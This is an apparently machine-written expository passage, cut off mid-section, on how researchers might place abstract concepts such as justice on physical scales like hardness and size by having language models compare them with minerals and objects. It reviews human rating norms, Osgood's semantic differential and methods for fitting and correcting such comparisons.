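# Placing abstract concepts on graded scales in language models by comparing them with physical things

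## Abstract concepts, graded scales and why physical comparisons might measure them

An abstract concept, such as justice, kindness or freedom, does not refer to any single thing that a person can see or touch. People nonetheless describe such concepts in physical terms. They call justice firm and kindness soft, and when asked, they can say whether love is "bigger" than a hush. These judgements place a concept on a graded dimension, a property that things have to a greater or lesser degree, such as hardness, size or pleasantness. Psychologists have collected such judgements since the mid-twentieth century. Researchers now put similar questions to language models, the computer systems behind chatbots, which learn to predict text from very large amounts of it.

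Physical comparison is attractive because the physical side can be checked. A scratch test can rank talc below quartz and quartz below diamond, but no instrument can measure the hardness of justice. A material or object with a known place on a physical scale can serve as a physical reference, and comparing an abstract concept with several references might place the concept on the same scale. Whether that position would mean anything depends on older arguments in psychology about what abstract concepts are and how people come to understand them.

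### What makes a concept abstract

*A Context-Sensitive and Non-Linguistic Approach to Abstract Concepts* (Langland-Hassan and Davis, 2022) distinguishes two ideas that the usual definitions of abstractness conflate. In the first sense, a concept is abstract when the things it covers differ greatly from one another. "Organism" is abstract in this sense, even though anyone who sees a dog sees an organism. In the second sense, a concept is abstract when nobody can perceive its referent. The number seven is abstract in this sense because it has no location, size or speed, but not in the first, because there is only one number seven and so no variety among its referents. Justice seems abstract in both senses, since just acts look little alike and none of them is justice itself.

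Variety clearly comes in degrees, rising from dog to mammal to animal to organism. Perceptibility is harder to grade because, strictly, a kind of thing is either perceptible or not, and for many ordinary kinds (conferences, universities, senators) it is hard to say which. Psychologists have mostly avoided this problem by asking people for ratings. In 2014 Marc Brysbaert and colleagues published ratings of concreteness, the degree to which a word refers to something people can experience through the senses, for some 37,000 English words. They told raters that concrete words name things the five senses reach directly, that people know the meanings of abstract words through other words, and that some words fall in between. They then asked for ratings from one to five.

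Langland-Hassan and Davis object that this middle category changes the question, because a rater who uses it must be judging something other than whether the senses can detect what the word refers to. They also cite correlations of only 0.26 to 0.35 between a word's concreteness and its specificity (how narrow a class it names), so the ratings don't track variety well either. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rise in perfect step, and 0 that they have no such relation. The objection is a good reason not to define abstractness by concreteness, but a weaker reason not to use concreteness as a measurement. People tend to process words with high ratings faster, so the ratings must capture some psychological difference, even if nobody can say exactly which.

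### Human norms

Researchers usually judge a model's answers by comparing them with human norms, which are average ratings of words by many people. Two collections of norms come up repeatedly in work on language models.

*The Glasgow Norms* (Scott, Keitel and colleagues, 2018) contains ratings of 5,553 English words from 829 people, with about 33 ratings per word on each of nine scales. Three of the scales concern emotion: valence (how positive or negative a word is), arousal (how exciting or calming) and dominance (how much control it makes the rater feel). The others are concreteness, imageability (how easily a mental picture comes), familiarity, the age at which the rater learned the word, association with men or women, and semantic size, which is how big a concept feels whether or not it has a physical size. "Wealth" counts as big on this scale and "unique" as small. The raters came from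 the University of Glasgow community and had a mean age of about 22, so the norms describe young Glaswegian students better than English speakers at large.

Each participant rated a list of words on all nine scales, so Scott and colleagues could measure how much the scales overlap. Concreteness and imageability correlate at 0.91, valence and dominance at 0.68, and even semantic size and arousal at 0.51. A word's nine ratings therefore provide much less information than nine independent ratings would.

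The second collection is larger and focuses more on the body. For *The Lancaster Sensorimotor Norms*, Lynott, Connell and colleagues (2019) asked 3,500 people to rate how much they experience each of 39,707 words through six senses, including interoception (sensations inside the body), and through actions with five parts of the body, such as the mouth and legs. Ratings ran from 0 (no experience at all) to 5.

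Neither collection includes a scale of hardness. The closest is the Lancaster question about touch, but it measures how strongly people experience something by touching it, so a pillow might score as high as a brick. Measuring how hard or soft people judge justice to be requires an older technique.

### The semantic differential

In *The Measurement of Meaning*, Osgood (1957) set out the semantic differential, in which a rater judges a concept by marking one of seven steps on a line between two opposite adjectives. For "father", the lines might run from happy to sad, hard to soft and slow to fast. The marked side of the line gives the direction of the judgement, and the distance from the middle gives its strength ("slightly", "quite" or "extremely"). Osgood pictured each pair of adjectives as a straight line through the centre of a space and each concept as a point in that space, so that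 the distance between two points measures their difference in meaning. Researchers now use much the same picture for language models.

In the first large study 100 students rated 20 concepts on 50 such lines. Sin, fraud and God were on the form along with boulder and feather, and the students judged all of them on the same scales, physical adjectives included. Osgood then applied factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying variables behind many correlated ones. Three factors stood out:

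| Factor | Typical scales | Share of the variance that the analysis extracted |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | good–bad, pleasant–unpleasant, kind–cruel | 69% |
| Potency | large–small, strong–weak, heavy–light | 15% |
| Activity | fast–slow, active–passive | 13% |

Osgood found the same three factors when he changed the raters and the procedure, and later studies by others have found them many times. The factors capture only part of meaning. In the first study they accounted for a little under half of the total variation in the ratings, and only some of the rest was noise.

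The hard–soft scale is a problem for physical comparisons because it reflected mainly potency but also, to a considerable extent, evaluation. In a second study, 40 students matched pairs of opposites without judging any particular concept, and they tended to match hard with bad. A person who rates justice as hard may therefore mean that it is strong or that it is unpleasant, and the rating doesn't distinguish between the two. The meaning of a scale also changes with the class of concepts being judged, which psychologists call concept-scale interaction. For example, "hard" means firm when it describes a mattress but severe when it describes a magistrate.

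When researchers choose the scales, people can always rate a concept on them, even if the scales have little to do with how people organise that concept. *Taxonomic structure in a set of abstract concepts* (2024) avoided this choice by showing 828 people three abstract nouns at a time and asking which was the odd one out. Of the 50 nouns, 39 fell into five stable groups related to positive emotion, negative emotion, quantity, thinking and social life. When the researchers regrouped the same nouns by ratings on scales fixed in advance, they found no sensible principle behind the groups. They judged this partly by using labels from the language model GPT-3, which is a soft criterion. A second experiment gave firmer support to the original five groups, because people responded faster to a word just after seeing another from the same group.

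### Do people understand abstract concepts through physical ones?

Osgood's method grew out of research on synaesthesia, in which people see colours or shapes when they hear music. In one experiment, 96 of 100 students without synaesthesia matched "loud" with "large". Osgood thought that people learn such pairings from regularities in the world. Large bells and large dogs make low sounds, for example, so people come to associate low pitch with large size. In his view, a metaphor lines up two dimensions and transfers a judgement from a point on one to the matching point on the other.

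In 1980, George Lakoff and Mark Johnson made a far broader claim, now called conceptual metaphor theory: people understand abstract matters through physical ones, and figures of speech only reflect this. On this view, people come to think of quantity as height because adding to a pile makes it higher, and so they talk of rising prices. They also draw on the experience of keeping their balance to think about the balance of power, or about justice. If the theory is right, the word "firm" is some evidence of how people understand justice, and a comparison with stones would draw on the same understanding. Critics reply that a pattern borrowed from physical experience contains too little to make up a whole concept, since someone who knew only that love resembles a journey would not know what love is.

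Some evidence does tie abstract concepts to the body. In *Multi-dimensional sensorimotor grounding of concrete and abstract categories*, Banks and Connell (2022) asked speakers of British English to name as many members as they could of 117 categories, then looked up those members in the Lancaster norms. On a combined scale of sensory and bodily experience that runs from 0 to about 11, members of abstract categories averaged 4.79 and members of concrete ones 5.23, a gap of only about 4 per cent of the scale. Many abstract categories scored higher than concrete ones.

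The finding is weaker support for physical comparison than it looks. The abstract categories included racket sports and social gatherings, whose members people can perceive with their senses. Banks and Connell also found that concrete categories drew more on the hands and on touch, which is how people judge hardness, while abstract categories drew more on hearing and interoception. Finally, a rating of how strongly people experience justice in the body doesn't show whether they understand it in terms of anything solid.

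The rival view is that people acquire abstract concepts mainly from language, with emotion supplying much of what the senses do not. *Abstract concepts and emotion* (Winter, 2023) reviews the evidence for both claims. The evidence for language is broad and includes findings that abstract words produce more activity than concrete ones in the language areas of the brain's left hemisphere, and that children with better language skills process abstract words better. The main evidence for emotion is that strongly positive and strongly negative words tend to get more abstract ratings than neutral ones. Winter gathered ratings in ten languages and found this pattern in all but Mandarin and Cantonese.

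Yet Winter concludes that emotion is not a general basis for abstract concepts. The tendency for abstract concepts to be more emotional than concrete ones comes from a small subset of words, and it reverses when researchers measure abstractness by something other than concreteness ratings. In some reaction-time experiments, emotion speeds up responses to abstract words, but in others it speeds up responses only to concrete ones. The rival view therefore has better support for the role of language than for the role of emotion. Most researchers in the field now accept that abstract concepts draw on both language and bodily experience, but they disagree about how much each contributes.

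Language models are relevant to this dispute because they can learn from text without any physical experience. If phrases such as "firm but fair" are enough to learn that justice is hard rather than soft, a model trained only on text could learn it.

### How a language model turns a word into vectors

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. We can think of a vector as a point in a space with one dimension per number, often several thousand in all. At this stage, the token "firm" has the same vector in a sentence about mattresses as in one about law offices.

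The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. In the most common design, the transformer, each layer has a step called attention, which mixes into each token's vector a weighted average of information from other tokens in the text. Another step then transforms each vector separately. The model adds the results to the vector it already had and passes the sum to the next layer. After the last layer, it converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token. The vector that a model computes for a piece of text at a given layer is called an activation, and a word has a different activation at every layer and in every sentence. Because of this, *Conceptual coherence for concrete categories* argues that it is unclear whether a word in a model has any meaning apart from its context, whereas human concepts have a core that stays fairly stable from task to task.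 A researcher who wants the model's vector for "justice" therefore has to choose a sentence and a layer, and a different choice might give a different answer.

A property such as size or hardness may increase along a line through the activation space, even if no single number in an activation represents it. Researchers call such a line a direction. A simple way to look for a size direction is to average the activations of words for large things and subtract the average for words for small things. Call the result *v*. To place a new word with activation *h* on the scale, one multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products, written *h · v*. A higher total puts the word further towards the large end. One can do the same calculation for "justice", which makes the method tempting but is also why it needs checks.

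A probe is a simple statistical model that researchers train to read a property from activations. The simplest kind predicts a rating as *w · h + b*, where *h* is the activation vector. Researchers fit the weights *w* and the constant *b* to human ratings of some words, then test the probe on words held out of training. Good predictions show that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it, since a probe can also pick up another property that correlates with the intended one, as arousal does with semantic size.

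Steering tests whether a model uses a direction. The researcher adds a multiple of the direction *v* to the activation *h* while the model is running, so that *h* becomes *h + αv*, and observes how the output changes. If pushing along a supposed hardness direction makes the model choose harder materials as matches for justice, the direction has some causal influence on its answers. Because a large enough push will disrupt almost any output, the size of α matters, and so does comparing the result with pushes in random directions.

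### The question for a model trained on text

Existing evidence suggests the answer may be mixed. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people and models on about 4,400 words from the Glasgow and Lancaster norms. According to Hong Kong Polytechnic University, where some of the work was done, the models resembled people most on features that do not involve the senses, less on sensory features and least on those that involve movement. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images as well as text, resembled people more than the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM did. All four models are now old, and they differ in much besides images, so the comparison cannot show how much training on images helps.

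People cannot touch justice or kindness any more than a language model can, so text may hold most of what there is to learn about how firm justice is and how soft kindness is. It is an open question whether a model trained only on text places these concepts on physical scales at all, and in what form. The model could repeat common phrases without any underlying scale, sort concepts by pleasantness and describe the result in words for hardness, or use the same internal direction for both stones and virtues.

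## Measuring a concept against a series of physical references

A researcher could test whether a model places justice on a scale of hardness by asking it to compare justice with talc, then quartz, then diamond, and looking for the point at which its answers change. No published study appears to have done this with a graded series of materials. The closest experiments compared abstract words with large and small objects, and other studies have tested how well models compare one material with another. This procedure is therefore a proposal, but it draws on established methods for turning comparisons into scales, most of which researchers have tried on language models.

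### The procedure

The researcher chooses a dimension, such as hardness, and a set of physical references whose order on it is known. For hardness, the obvious set is the ten minerals of the Mohs scale, from talc (1) to diamond (10). The researcher then asks the model to compare the concept with each reference, using questions such as "Which is harder, justice or quartz?" The prompts present each pair in both orders and in several wordings. Ten references, two orders and four wordings make 80 prompts for each concept.

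Asking a model for a number from 1 to 10 is simpler than making comparisons, but models tend to use only a few of the numbers. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) asked five open models to rate political texts from 1 to 9. Llama-3.3-70B gave either 1 or 8 to most of the campaign advertisements it rated for negativity. Comparing the texts in pairs produced better measurements than these raw ratings, but averaging all nine numbers, weighted by the probability the model gave each, worked better than both. Accuracy alone is therefore a weak reason to prefer comparisons. A better reason is that anyone can test whether something is "harder than quartz", while "7 out of 10 for hardness" has no fixed meaning.

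A researcher can often read the model's next-token probabilities for "justice" and "quartz" and divide the first by the sum of the two. If the model's provider does not reveal these probabilities, or the model writes out reasoning before it answers, the researcher can repeat the question many times and count the answers. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, compared this use of probabilities with a cruder method that records only which option got more than half, and found that the cruder method sometimes ranks items better because a model's probabilities can be inconsistent with one another. The cruder method would work poorly here because it would turn a gradual change in the answers into a sudden step and lose the information about sensitivity.

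### Fitting the curve

The last step is to fit a curve to the probabilities:

P(concept exceeds reference *r*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k*(*s* − *r*)))

Here *r* is the known place of the reference on the scale, *s* is the position of the concept and *k* is the model's sensitivity. When *r* equals *s*, the probability is one half, so *s* is the point where the model chooses the concept and the reference equally often. If P is this probability, the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), equal *k*(*s* − *r*). The log-odds therefore fall in a straight line as the references get harder. The line crosses zero at *s*, and its steepness is *k*.

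This is closely related to the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn wins and losses in paired comparisons into scores. In the ordinary version, all the scores are unknown and there is no slope *k*. Qian and colleagues gave each of several models its own slope, but they point out that the slope can't be determined when there is only one model, because doubling every score and halving the slope leaves every probability unchanged. Fixing the references' values in advance solves this problem, but it also makes *k* depend on the values chosen, which matters a great deal.

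Sensitivity also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 halves the log-odds, which halves *k* and leaves *s* unchanged. Comparing two models' sensitivity is therefore fair only if both run at the same temperature.

### An invented example

Suppose that a model's answers put justice at *s* = 6 with *k* = 1, and kindness at *s* = 2.5 with *k* = 0.5. These numbers are invented, and no model produced them. The formula then gives the following probabilities that the model will call the concept harder than each mineral:

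| Reference | Mohs number | Justice (invented) | Kindness (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talc | 1 | 0.99 | 0.68 |
| Gypsum | 2 | 0.98 | 0.56 |
| Calcite | 3 | 0.95 | 0.44 |
| Fluorite | 4 | 0.88 | 0.32 |
| Apatite | 5 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Orthoclase | 6 | 0.50 | 0.15 |
| Quartz | 7 | 0.27 | 0.10 |
| Topaz | 8 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Corundum | 9 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Diamond | 10 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A concept's position can be estimated from the model's answers, and two references are enough to show how. The log-odds for justice are 2 against fluorite and −2 against topaz. They fall by 4 over four steps of the scale, so *k* is 1, and they reach zero halfway, at 6. For kindness, the log-odds are 0.75 against talc and −0.75 against fluorite. They fall by 1.5 over three steps, so *k* is 0.5, and they reach zero at 2.5. A real study would use all ten minerals and fit a line to the results.

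The slopes show how definite the model's answers are. For justice, the probability falls from 75 to 25 per cent within about 2.2 steps of the scale, so moving one or two minerals along it is enough to change the usual answer. The same fall takes about 4.4 steps for kindness, which the model judges to be harder than even talc, the softest mineral, only about two times in three. If the slope *k* were zero, the model would give the same answer whatever the reference, and the concept would have no position on the scale.

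Because the slopes are unequal, the two curves cross. Kindness is slightly more likely than justice to count as harder than diamond (0.023 against 0.018), even though its position is far lower. A study that used a single reference could therefore put two concepts in the wrong order, especially if the reference was far from both.

### Order and quantity in hardness scales

Most arithmetic on a position such as 6 is invalid. The Mohs scale, for example, is based on a scratch test. If mineral A scratches mineral B and B does not scratch A, then A is harder. The numbers from 1 to 10 record only the ranking of the ten benchmark minerals, and Camilli and Suter (2024), in *NLP Cluster Analysis of Common Core State Standards and NAEP Item Specifications*, note that letters would work just as well. Such a scale is ordinal. It has an order but no unit, so differences and ratios between its values are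 meaningless.

The Vickers test, by contrast, presses a diamond into a surface and divides the force by the area of the dent. The result has a unit and a true zero, so one metal can be twice as hard as another. Equal differences in Vickers hardness also mean the same thing everywhere on the scale, which is the defining property of an interval scale.

The invented positions therefore don't show that justice is 3.5 steps harder than kindness, or more than twice as hard. The formula itself has the same problem, because it subtracts *r* from *s*. Suppose the minerals are relabeled with the squares of their Mohs numbers (1, 4, 9 and so on up to 100). The order is the same, so the new labels are as legitimate as the old ones. Fitting the same answers against fluorite (now 16) and topaz (now 64) puts justice at 40, between orthoclase and quartz, when before it was level with orthoclase. The order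 of the sensitivities also reverses. Justice now has a *k* of about 0.083 and kindness a *k* of 0.1, so kindness, which seemed to have the vaguer position, now seems to have the sharper one.

The model usually places justice above fluorite and below topaz, and relabelling the scale cannot change that. Testing the minerals in between can narrow justice's position to the gap between two neighbours, but an ordinal scale allows nothing more precise. Researchers can still compare the sensitivity of two concepts if they use the same two references for both, because relabelling then changes both slopes by the same factor.

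Vickers values would remove the arbitrary labels, but they have problems too. *Towards the theory of hardness of materials* (2010) says that hardness involves permanent deformation and brittle failure as well as elasticity, and that it varies with grain size. Diamond made of nanometre-sized grains is much harder than ordinary diamond, so the name of a material may not correspond to a single value. *Myths about new ultrahard phases* (2018) adds that a hardness value depends on the measurement method as well as the material. Indentation tests assume that the indenter is several times harder than the sample, so they are least reliable for the hardest materials, such as diamond.

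Even perfectly accurate measurements of the references would put numbers only on the physical side of the comparison. A match between justice and a steel of known Vickers hardness would mean that the model chose the two equally often. Equal physical steps might still have unequal effects on the model's answers, as they do on people's. People's ability to notice a difference often depends on its size relative to the whole (the Weber fraction).

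Another problem is that Mohs and Vickers measure resistance to scratching and denting, whereas people who call kindness soft are probably thinking of something like a pillow, which is soft because it gives way. If a model rated kindness softer than all ten Mohs minerals, its curve would never cross the halfway point within the scale, and the researcher could say only that kindness belongs somewhere below talc, the softest of them. A series running from wool through rubber and wood to stone might suit the concept better, but researchers would first need a physical measure that covers all of those materials.

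### Checking that the model can order the references

The method works only if the model puts the references in the right order, so the researcher should ask it the same questions about pairs of minerals before testing any concept. The answers also serve as a baseline. If the curve for apatite against the other minerals is steep and the curve for justice is shallow, the vagueness comes from justice and not from a general uncertainty about hardness.

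Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Can Language Models Understand Physical Concepts?*, ran an early test of whether language models can compare the hardness, mass and temperature of physical things. They used Mohs values from Wikipedia to build 1,016 comparisons of hardness, such as talc with titanium, and added 654 of mass and 422 of temperature. They gave the text-only OPT models pairs of sentences, one true and one false, that differed only in the adjective ("softer" or "harder"), and counted an answer as correct when the model gave the true sentence a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The largest OPT model, with 175 billion parameters, scored 57 per cent on hardness, 60 on temperature and 50 on mass. The text half of CLIP, a far smaller model that learns to match captions with images, scored 70 per cent on hardness, but Li and colleagues reported its score for whichever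 adjective worked best, which inflates the result.

A researcher could not have measured the hardness of justice with OPT, because the model barely distinguished one material from another. Those results are now out of date. The ten Mohs minerals appear in order in many textbooks and web pages, so a current model can probably recite them. But reciting the list is easier than applying it, so a good check would include materials not on the list, such as copper (about 3) and window glass (about 5.5).

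Ehrenhofer, Wallmersperger and Cuniberti (2025), in *What do Large Language Models know about materials?*, asked small open models for the melting points of the chemical elements. The larger ones got more of them right, but even these gave a melting point for helium, which does not freeze at normal pressure. A model that gives a value where none exists might also give one for justice. Ehrenhofer et al. suggest telling the model that it may answer that there is no value.

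Consistent answers can still be wrong. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, tested 25 models on four tasks in materials science, running each question ten times. When asked for numerical properties, models without extra training often gave nearly the same wrong number each time. A model could likewise place justice at the same point on a scale every time without that position reflecting any knowledge. For one property, the band gap, which governs how well a material conducts electricity, the researchers could predict the true value better from the models' inner layers than from their written answers. A model that orders the references badly in its answers may therefore still contain the information needed to order them well, though the effect was much weaker for a second property. The performance of four GPT models also varied by 9 to 43 per cent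 over 18 months, so researchers need to repeat the check whenever they change models.

Scratch hardness is a safer choice of dimension than something like durability, which combines several properties. In *AFFORDANCE20Q* (2026), a test in which models ask questions to work out what an object can do, success was highest where a single physical property determined the answer. The success rate was 51 per cent for letting light through but only 4 per cent for sinking in water, which depends on the material, whether the object is hollow and whether it absorbs water.

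### Order effects and contradictory answers

Models often favour the first or second option regardless of what the options are. Qian and colleagues therefore ask each question in both orders and average the results. Averaging keeps the halfway point of the curve in place, so *s* doesn't change, but it makes the curve too flat. For example, if a model chooses justice over fluorite with probability 0.95 when justice comes first and 0.73 when it comes second, the average is 0.84, whereas the probability without order bias would be 0.88.

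Anyone interested in sensitivity should therefore estimate the bias instead. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends adding a term for it, *γ*, to the formula, so in this procedure the log-odds would become *k*(*s* − *r*) + *γ* when the concept comes first and *k*(*s* − *r*) − *γ* when it comes second. One shared *γ* is probably enough. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) let the bias vary by feature. The biases did differ, but because the order of presentation was random, the scores moved by a median of only 1 per cent of their spread.

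Contradictory answers are harder to deal with. A model might call justice harder than quartz, quartz harder than fluorite, and fluorite harder than justice. No position for justice fits all three answers. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, count such cycles with an old statistic called the coefficient of consistency:

*ζ* = 1 − *T* / *T*max

*T* is the number of three-item cycles, and *T*max is the largest number possible given how many items are being compared. A value of 1 means there are no cycles, and 0 means there are as many as possible.

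This coefficient can mislead when the references are well known. Suppose a model's comparisons order ten minerals perfectly but place a concept above the five hardest and below the five softest. The comparisons involving the concept are then as contradictory as possible, and they produce 25 cycles. The maximum for 11 items is 55, so *ζ* is still about 0.55. Counting cycles only in the 45 sets of three that include the concept fixes this.

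A method can also be consistent within one run but unstable between runs. Pokharel and colleagues point out that a method that shuffled the items at random and then answered in line with the shuffled order would produce no cycles, but its ranking would change every time. They found a milder version of this when models ranked homeless households and emergency patients by priority. Llama produced the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings agreed best from one run to the next. The position of justice on a scale should therefore be based on several complete runs.

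Some cycles are not random errors. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven open models compare 50 items in each of four sets, two of which were factual (the populations of American cities and the half-lives of isotopes). The researchers used four wordings, showed each pair in both orders and labelled the options at random. The models still contradicted themselves more than random error around a single ranking could explain, even within one wording and one order. Chawla and colleagues propose that a model's answers mix several rankings, each consistent in itself. A mix of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did, although two of the seven models needed only one ranking for both factual sets.

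For abstract concepts a mixture is quite plausible, because "hard" and "soft" each have several senses. Suppose a model places kindness at 1.5 in half of its answers and, taking kindness to be resilient, at 7 in the other half. It would choose kindness about half the time against every mineral in between. A single curve fitted to these answers would be shallow and would cross the halfway mark a little above 4, a value that matches neither reading. Plotting the raw probabilities would show the flat stretch in the middle. Stating the intended sense in the prompt ("harder, in the sense of resisting pressure") should separate the two readings.

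### Refusals to compare unlike things

A model may also reply that justice has no hardness. Osgood's students rated sin and boulder on the same physical scales, so the question is not absurd to people, but a refusal is a reasonable answer. Researchers usually force a choice, and some models then choose at random. Chawla and colleagues allow for this by assuming that a model answers at random with probability *α* and otherwise follows the curve:

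P = *α*/2 + (1 − *α*) / (1 + exp(−*k*(*s* − *r*)))

If *α* is 0.4, the probability always stays between 0.2 and 0.8. A fit that ignored random answers would therefore underestimate the sensitivity *k*. References far from the concept can help distinguish low sensitivity from random answers, because with a low *k* alone the probability still approaches 0 or 1 when the difference in hardness is large enough, while with random answers it stays within the narrower range.

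Forcing a choice also hides how often the model would have declined to choose. Repeating the questions with "neither" as an option would show this. If the model nearly always answers "neither" for justice and never for topaz, its forced answers about justice are weak evidence that it places justice on the scale when it isn't told to choose.

### Stock phrases and familiar materials

English has many phrases like "rock-solid justice", and a model could use them to answer without comparing anything. Ehrenhofer and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "iron will" and "silver bullet" add non-physical meanings to a model's vectors for those metals, although they did not test this. One control is to use two references of similar hardness, only one of which is common in figures of speech. Iron and fluorite, for example, both have a Mohs hardness of about 4. If a model rates justice as harder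 than fluorite but softer than iron, something other than hardness is affecting its answers.

A related worry is that a model might choose whichever answer makes the better metaphor. In *Beyond Analogy*, Ichien and Holyoak (2026) asked 202 people to rate metaphors from −3 (terrible) to 3 (excellent). They made the metaphors from 20 analogies, using the form "old age is the evening of life", and put the words of some in an order that broke the analogy. Metaphors that preserved the analogy averaged 1.56, and the others averaged 0.34. Among those that preserved it, people preferred metaphors that compared the topic (old age) to a more general concept (evening). They also preferred the topic's domain (life) to be more general and more familiar than the topic. Whether one word was more concrete than another had no reliable effect.

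That last result is weak evidence against the idea that people use concrete things to explain abstract concepts like justice. The words in the experiment had an average concreteness of 4.35 out of 5, so few of the topics were abstract. The finding about generality is more useful here, because a model that has learned human preferences in metaphor might treat "stone" and "orthoclase" differently just because "stone" is more general. A series of references should therefore not mix broad words with the names of particular minerals.

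Familiarity could distort the answers in a similar way, because diamond and quartz appear in text far more often than apatite. Venugopal and colleagues found that after extra training on facts about materials, models were more accurate when the correct answer had appeared often in the training questions. Models without that training showed no such pattern, so the size of the effect in an ordinary model is uncertain. Comparing iron with fluorite cannot separate the effect of familiarity from that of figurative use, because iron is both the more familiar word and the one with more figurative uses. Describing a mineral without naming it ("a mineral that scratches calcite but not apatite") would remove most of both influences. Researchers could also invent a name for a mineral and state its hardness in the prompt. If the position of justice stays the same with invented minerals, neither stock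 phrases nor familiarity can explain it.

### Response bias

A model may also favour one kind of answer, such as the abstract word, whatever the question. If this adds a constant *b* to the log-odds, the fitted position moves by *b*/*k*. With *b* = 0.5, justice in the invented example would move up by half a step and kindness by a full step, so the distance between them would change too. Asking the opposite question as well, such as "Which is softer, justice or quartz?", controls for this. A preference for the abstract word raises its probability in both versions, whereas a judgement about hardness raises it in one and lowers it in the other. Subtracting the second log-odds from the first and halving the result leaves *k*(*s* − *r*).

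Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, measured how much such tendencies matter when models rate words. They collected 74.9 million ratings from 10 open models, covering more than 100,000 words and 14 properties, including valence, concreteness and experience through touch. Each model rated each word five times, which allowed the researchers to split every rating into parts:

rating = overall average + consensus about the word + the model's general bias + the model's own view of that word + noise

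Consensus accounted for 32.1 per cent of the variation on average, and differences between models on particular words accounted for 16.9 per cent. General bias and noise made up the rest. The share due to these word-specific differences ranged from 4.8 per cent for valence to 34.0 per cent for association with men or women. The differences were also coherent, in that a model's departures from the consensus on 13 properties helped to predict its departures on the remaining one.

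The same design would work for positions on a hardness scale, with several models, many concepts and repeated runs. If two models place justice at different points, it could show whether the difference is specific to justice or whether one model tends to rate all concepts as harder. It could not show which placement is right, and agreement between models would not show that a placement is right either, because models trained on similar text may share the same stock phrases.

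## Semantic size: comparing abstract words with large and small objects

Researchers have come closest to the procedure described above when studying size. They have asked people, and later language models, whether an abstract word is more like a large object or a small one. A common example matches love with a spaceship and hush with dust. These experiments use only three sizes of object, so they can't give a word a precise position on a scale. They can show whether choices follow size, but they don't settle the harder question of what "big" means for something that has no dimensions.

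### How big people think abstract words are

For the Glasgow norms, Scott and colleagues told raters that size meant a thing's "dimensions, magnitude, or extent" and asked them to rate each word from 1 to 7. The average rating across words was 4.09.

Words rated as bigger in meaning tend to be more abstract (size and concreteness correlate at −0.41). They also tend to be more emotional, whether positive or negative. A straight line from negative to positive valence explains less than 1 per cent of the variation in size, but a curve that rises at both ends explains 19 per cent. Familiarity is almost unrelated to size. Scott and colleagues could compare their other eight scales with older norms, but they found no earlier ratings of size.

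People also recognise words faster when they refer to something big. In *Semantic Size of Abstract Concepts*, Yao, Vasiljevic and colleagues (2013) showed 60 people 220 real words mixed with 220 invented ones, such as "zocker", and timed how long they took to decide which were real. Half of the real words were abstract, and the researchers matched big and small words for length and frequency. People took an average of 564 milliseconds to recognise big abstract words and 582 for small ones. For concrete words the times were 542 and 556, so the advantage for big words was about the same for ideas as for objects. Scott and colleagues later found the same advantage across 4,568 words, after allowing for ten other properties, including frequency and arousal.

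*What can size tell us about abstract conceptual processing?* (Yao, Taylor and Sereno, 2022) links abstract words to physical size more directly. In its first experiment, people chose objects to complete metaphors about abstract words, and tended to choose larger objects for bigger concepts. In the second, people did better with words when the print size matched the size of the concept, and the effect was about as strong for abstract words as for concrete ones.

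### Size and emotional arousal

People can't see how big a crisis is, so they must judge its size in some other way. In the 2013 study, Yao and colleagues proposed that they do so partly by emotional arousal. Separate raters had scored the words on 100-point scales. Average arousal was 66 for big abstract words and 41 for small ones, compared with 51 for big objects and 37 for small ones. Across all 220 words, size and arousal correlated at 0.73. The correlation in the Glasgow norms is only 0.51, probably because the 2013 list contained only clearly big or clearly small words, and leaving out the middle of a range tends to raise a correlation.

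If the size of an abstract word comes partly from arousal, arousal should also explain part of the speed advantage of words with larger meanings. The researchers split the effect of size on response times into a direct part and a part that ran through arousal. Among words near the abstract end of their list, each extra point of size cut the response time by 0.43 milliseconds directly and by another 0.19 through arousal, so arousal accounted for a little under a third of the effect. Near the concrete end, the part through arousal was only 0.08 milliseconds per point, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

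The researchers concluded that arousal is part of what size means for abstract words, whereas for objects it is a reaction that follows recognition. The evidence for this contrast is weaker than their conclusion suggests, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the abstract words, 0.005 to 0.37 milliseconds, mostly overlaps with the interval for the concrete ones. The finding that size had its own effect in both groups is better supported. The researchers suggested that this effect occurs because a big concept such as "disaster" brings more situations to mind than a small one such as "incident".

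The third experiment in the 2022 study is also evidence against equating size with arousal. Print size had a large effect when people judged how big a word was, but a much smaller one when they judged how emotional it was. If the two judgements drew on the same thing, print size should have affected both about equally. Winter's conclusion that emotional grounding fits only a small subset of abstract concepts is another reason for doubt.

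### The metaphor test for language models

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *How Deep is Love in LLMs' Hearts?*, gave a larger version of the metaphor test to 74 people and 21 language models. (The first author, Yao Yao, is not the Bo Yao who led the two earlier studies.) Eight of the models had learned only from text, and the other 13 were multimodal, which here means they had also learned from images. The 21 models ranged from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to small open models in the Yi, Qwen, Mistral, Vicuna and Llama families. Newer models have since superseded all of them.

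The researchers took their words from the Glasgow norms. They counted a word as abstract if its concreteness rating was below 3 out of 7 and as concrete if it was above 5. Big words had a size rating above 5, medium ones between 3.5 and 4.5, and small ones below 3. This gave 64 pairs of abstract words, each with one big word and one small word of the same length. The sizes of the reference objects therefore came from people's ratings rather than physical measurements.

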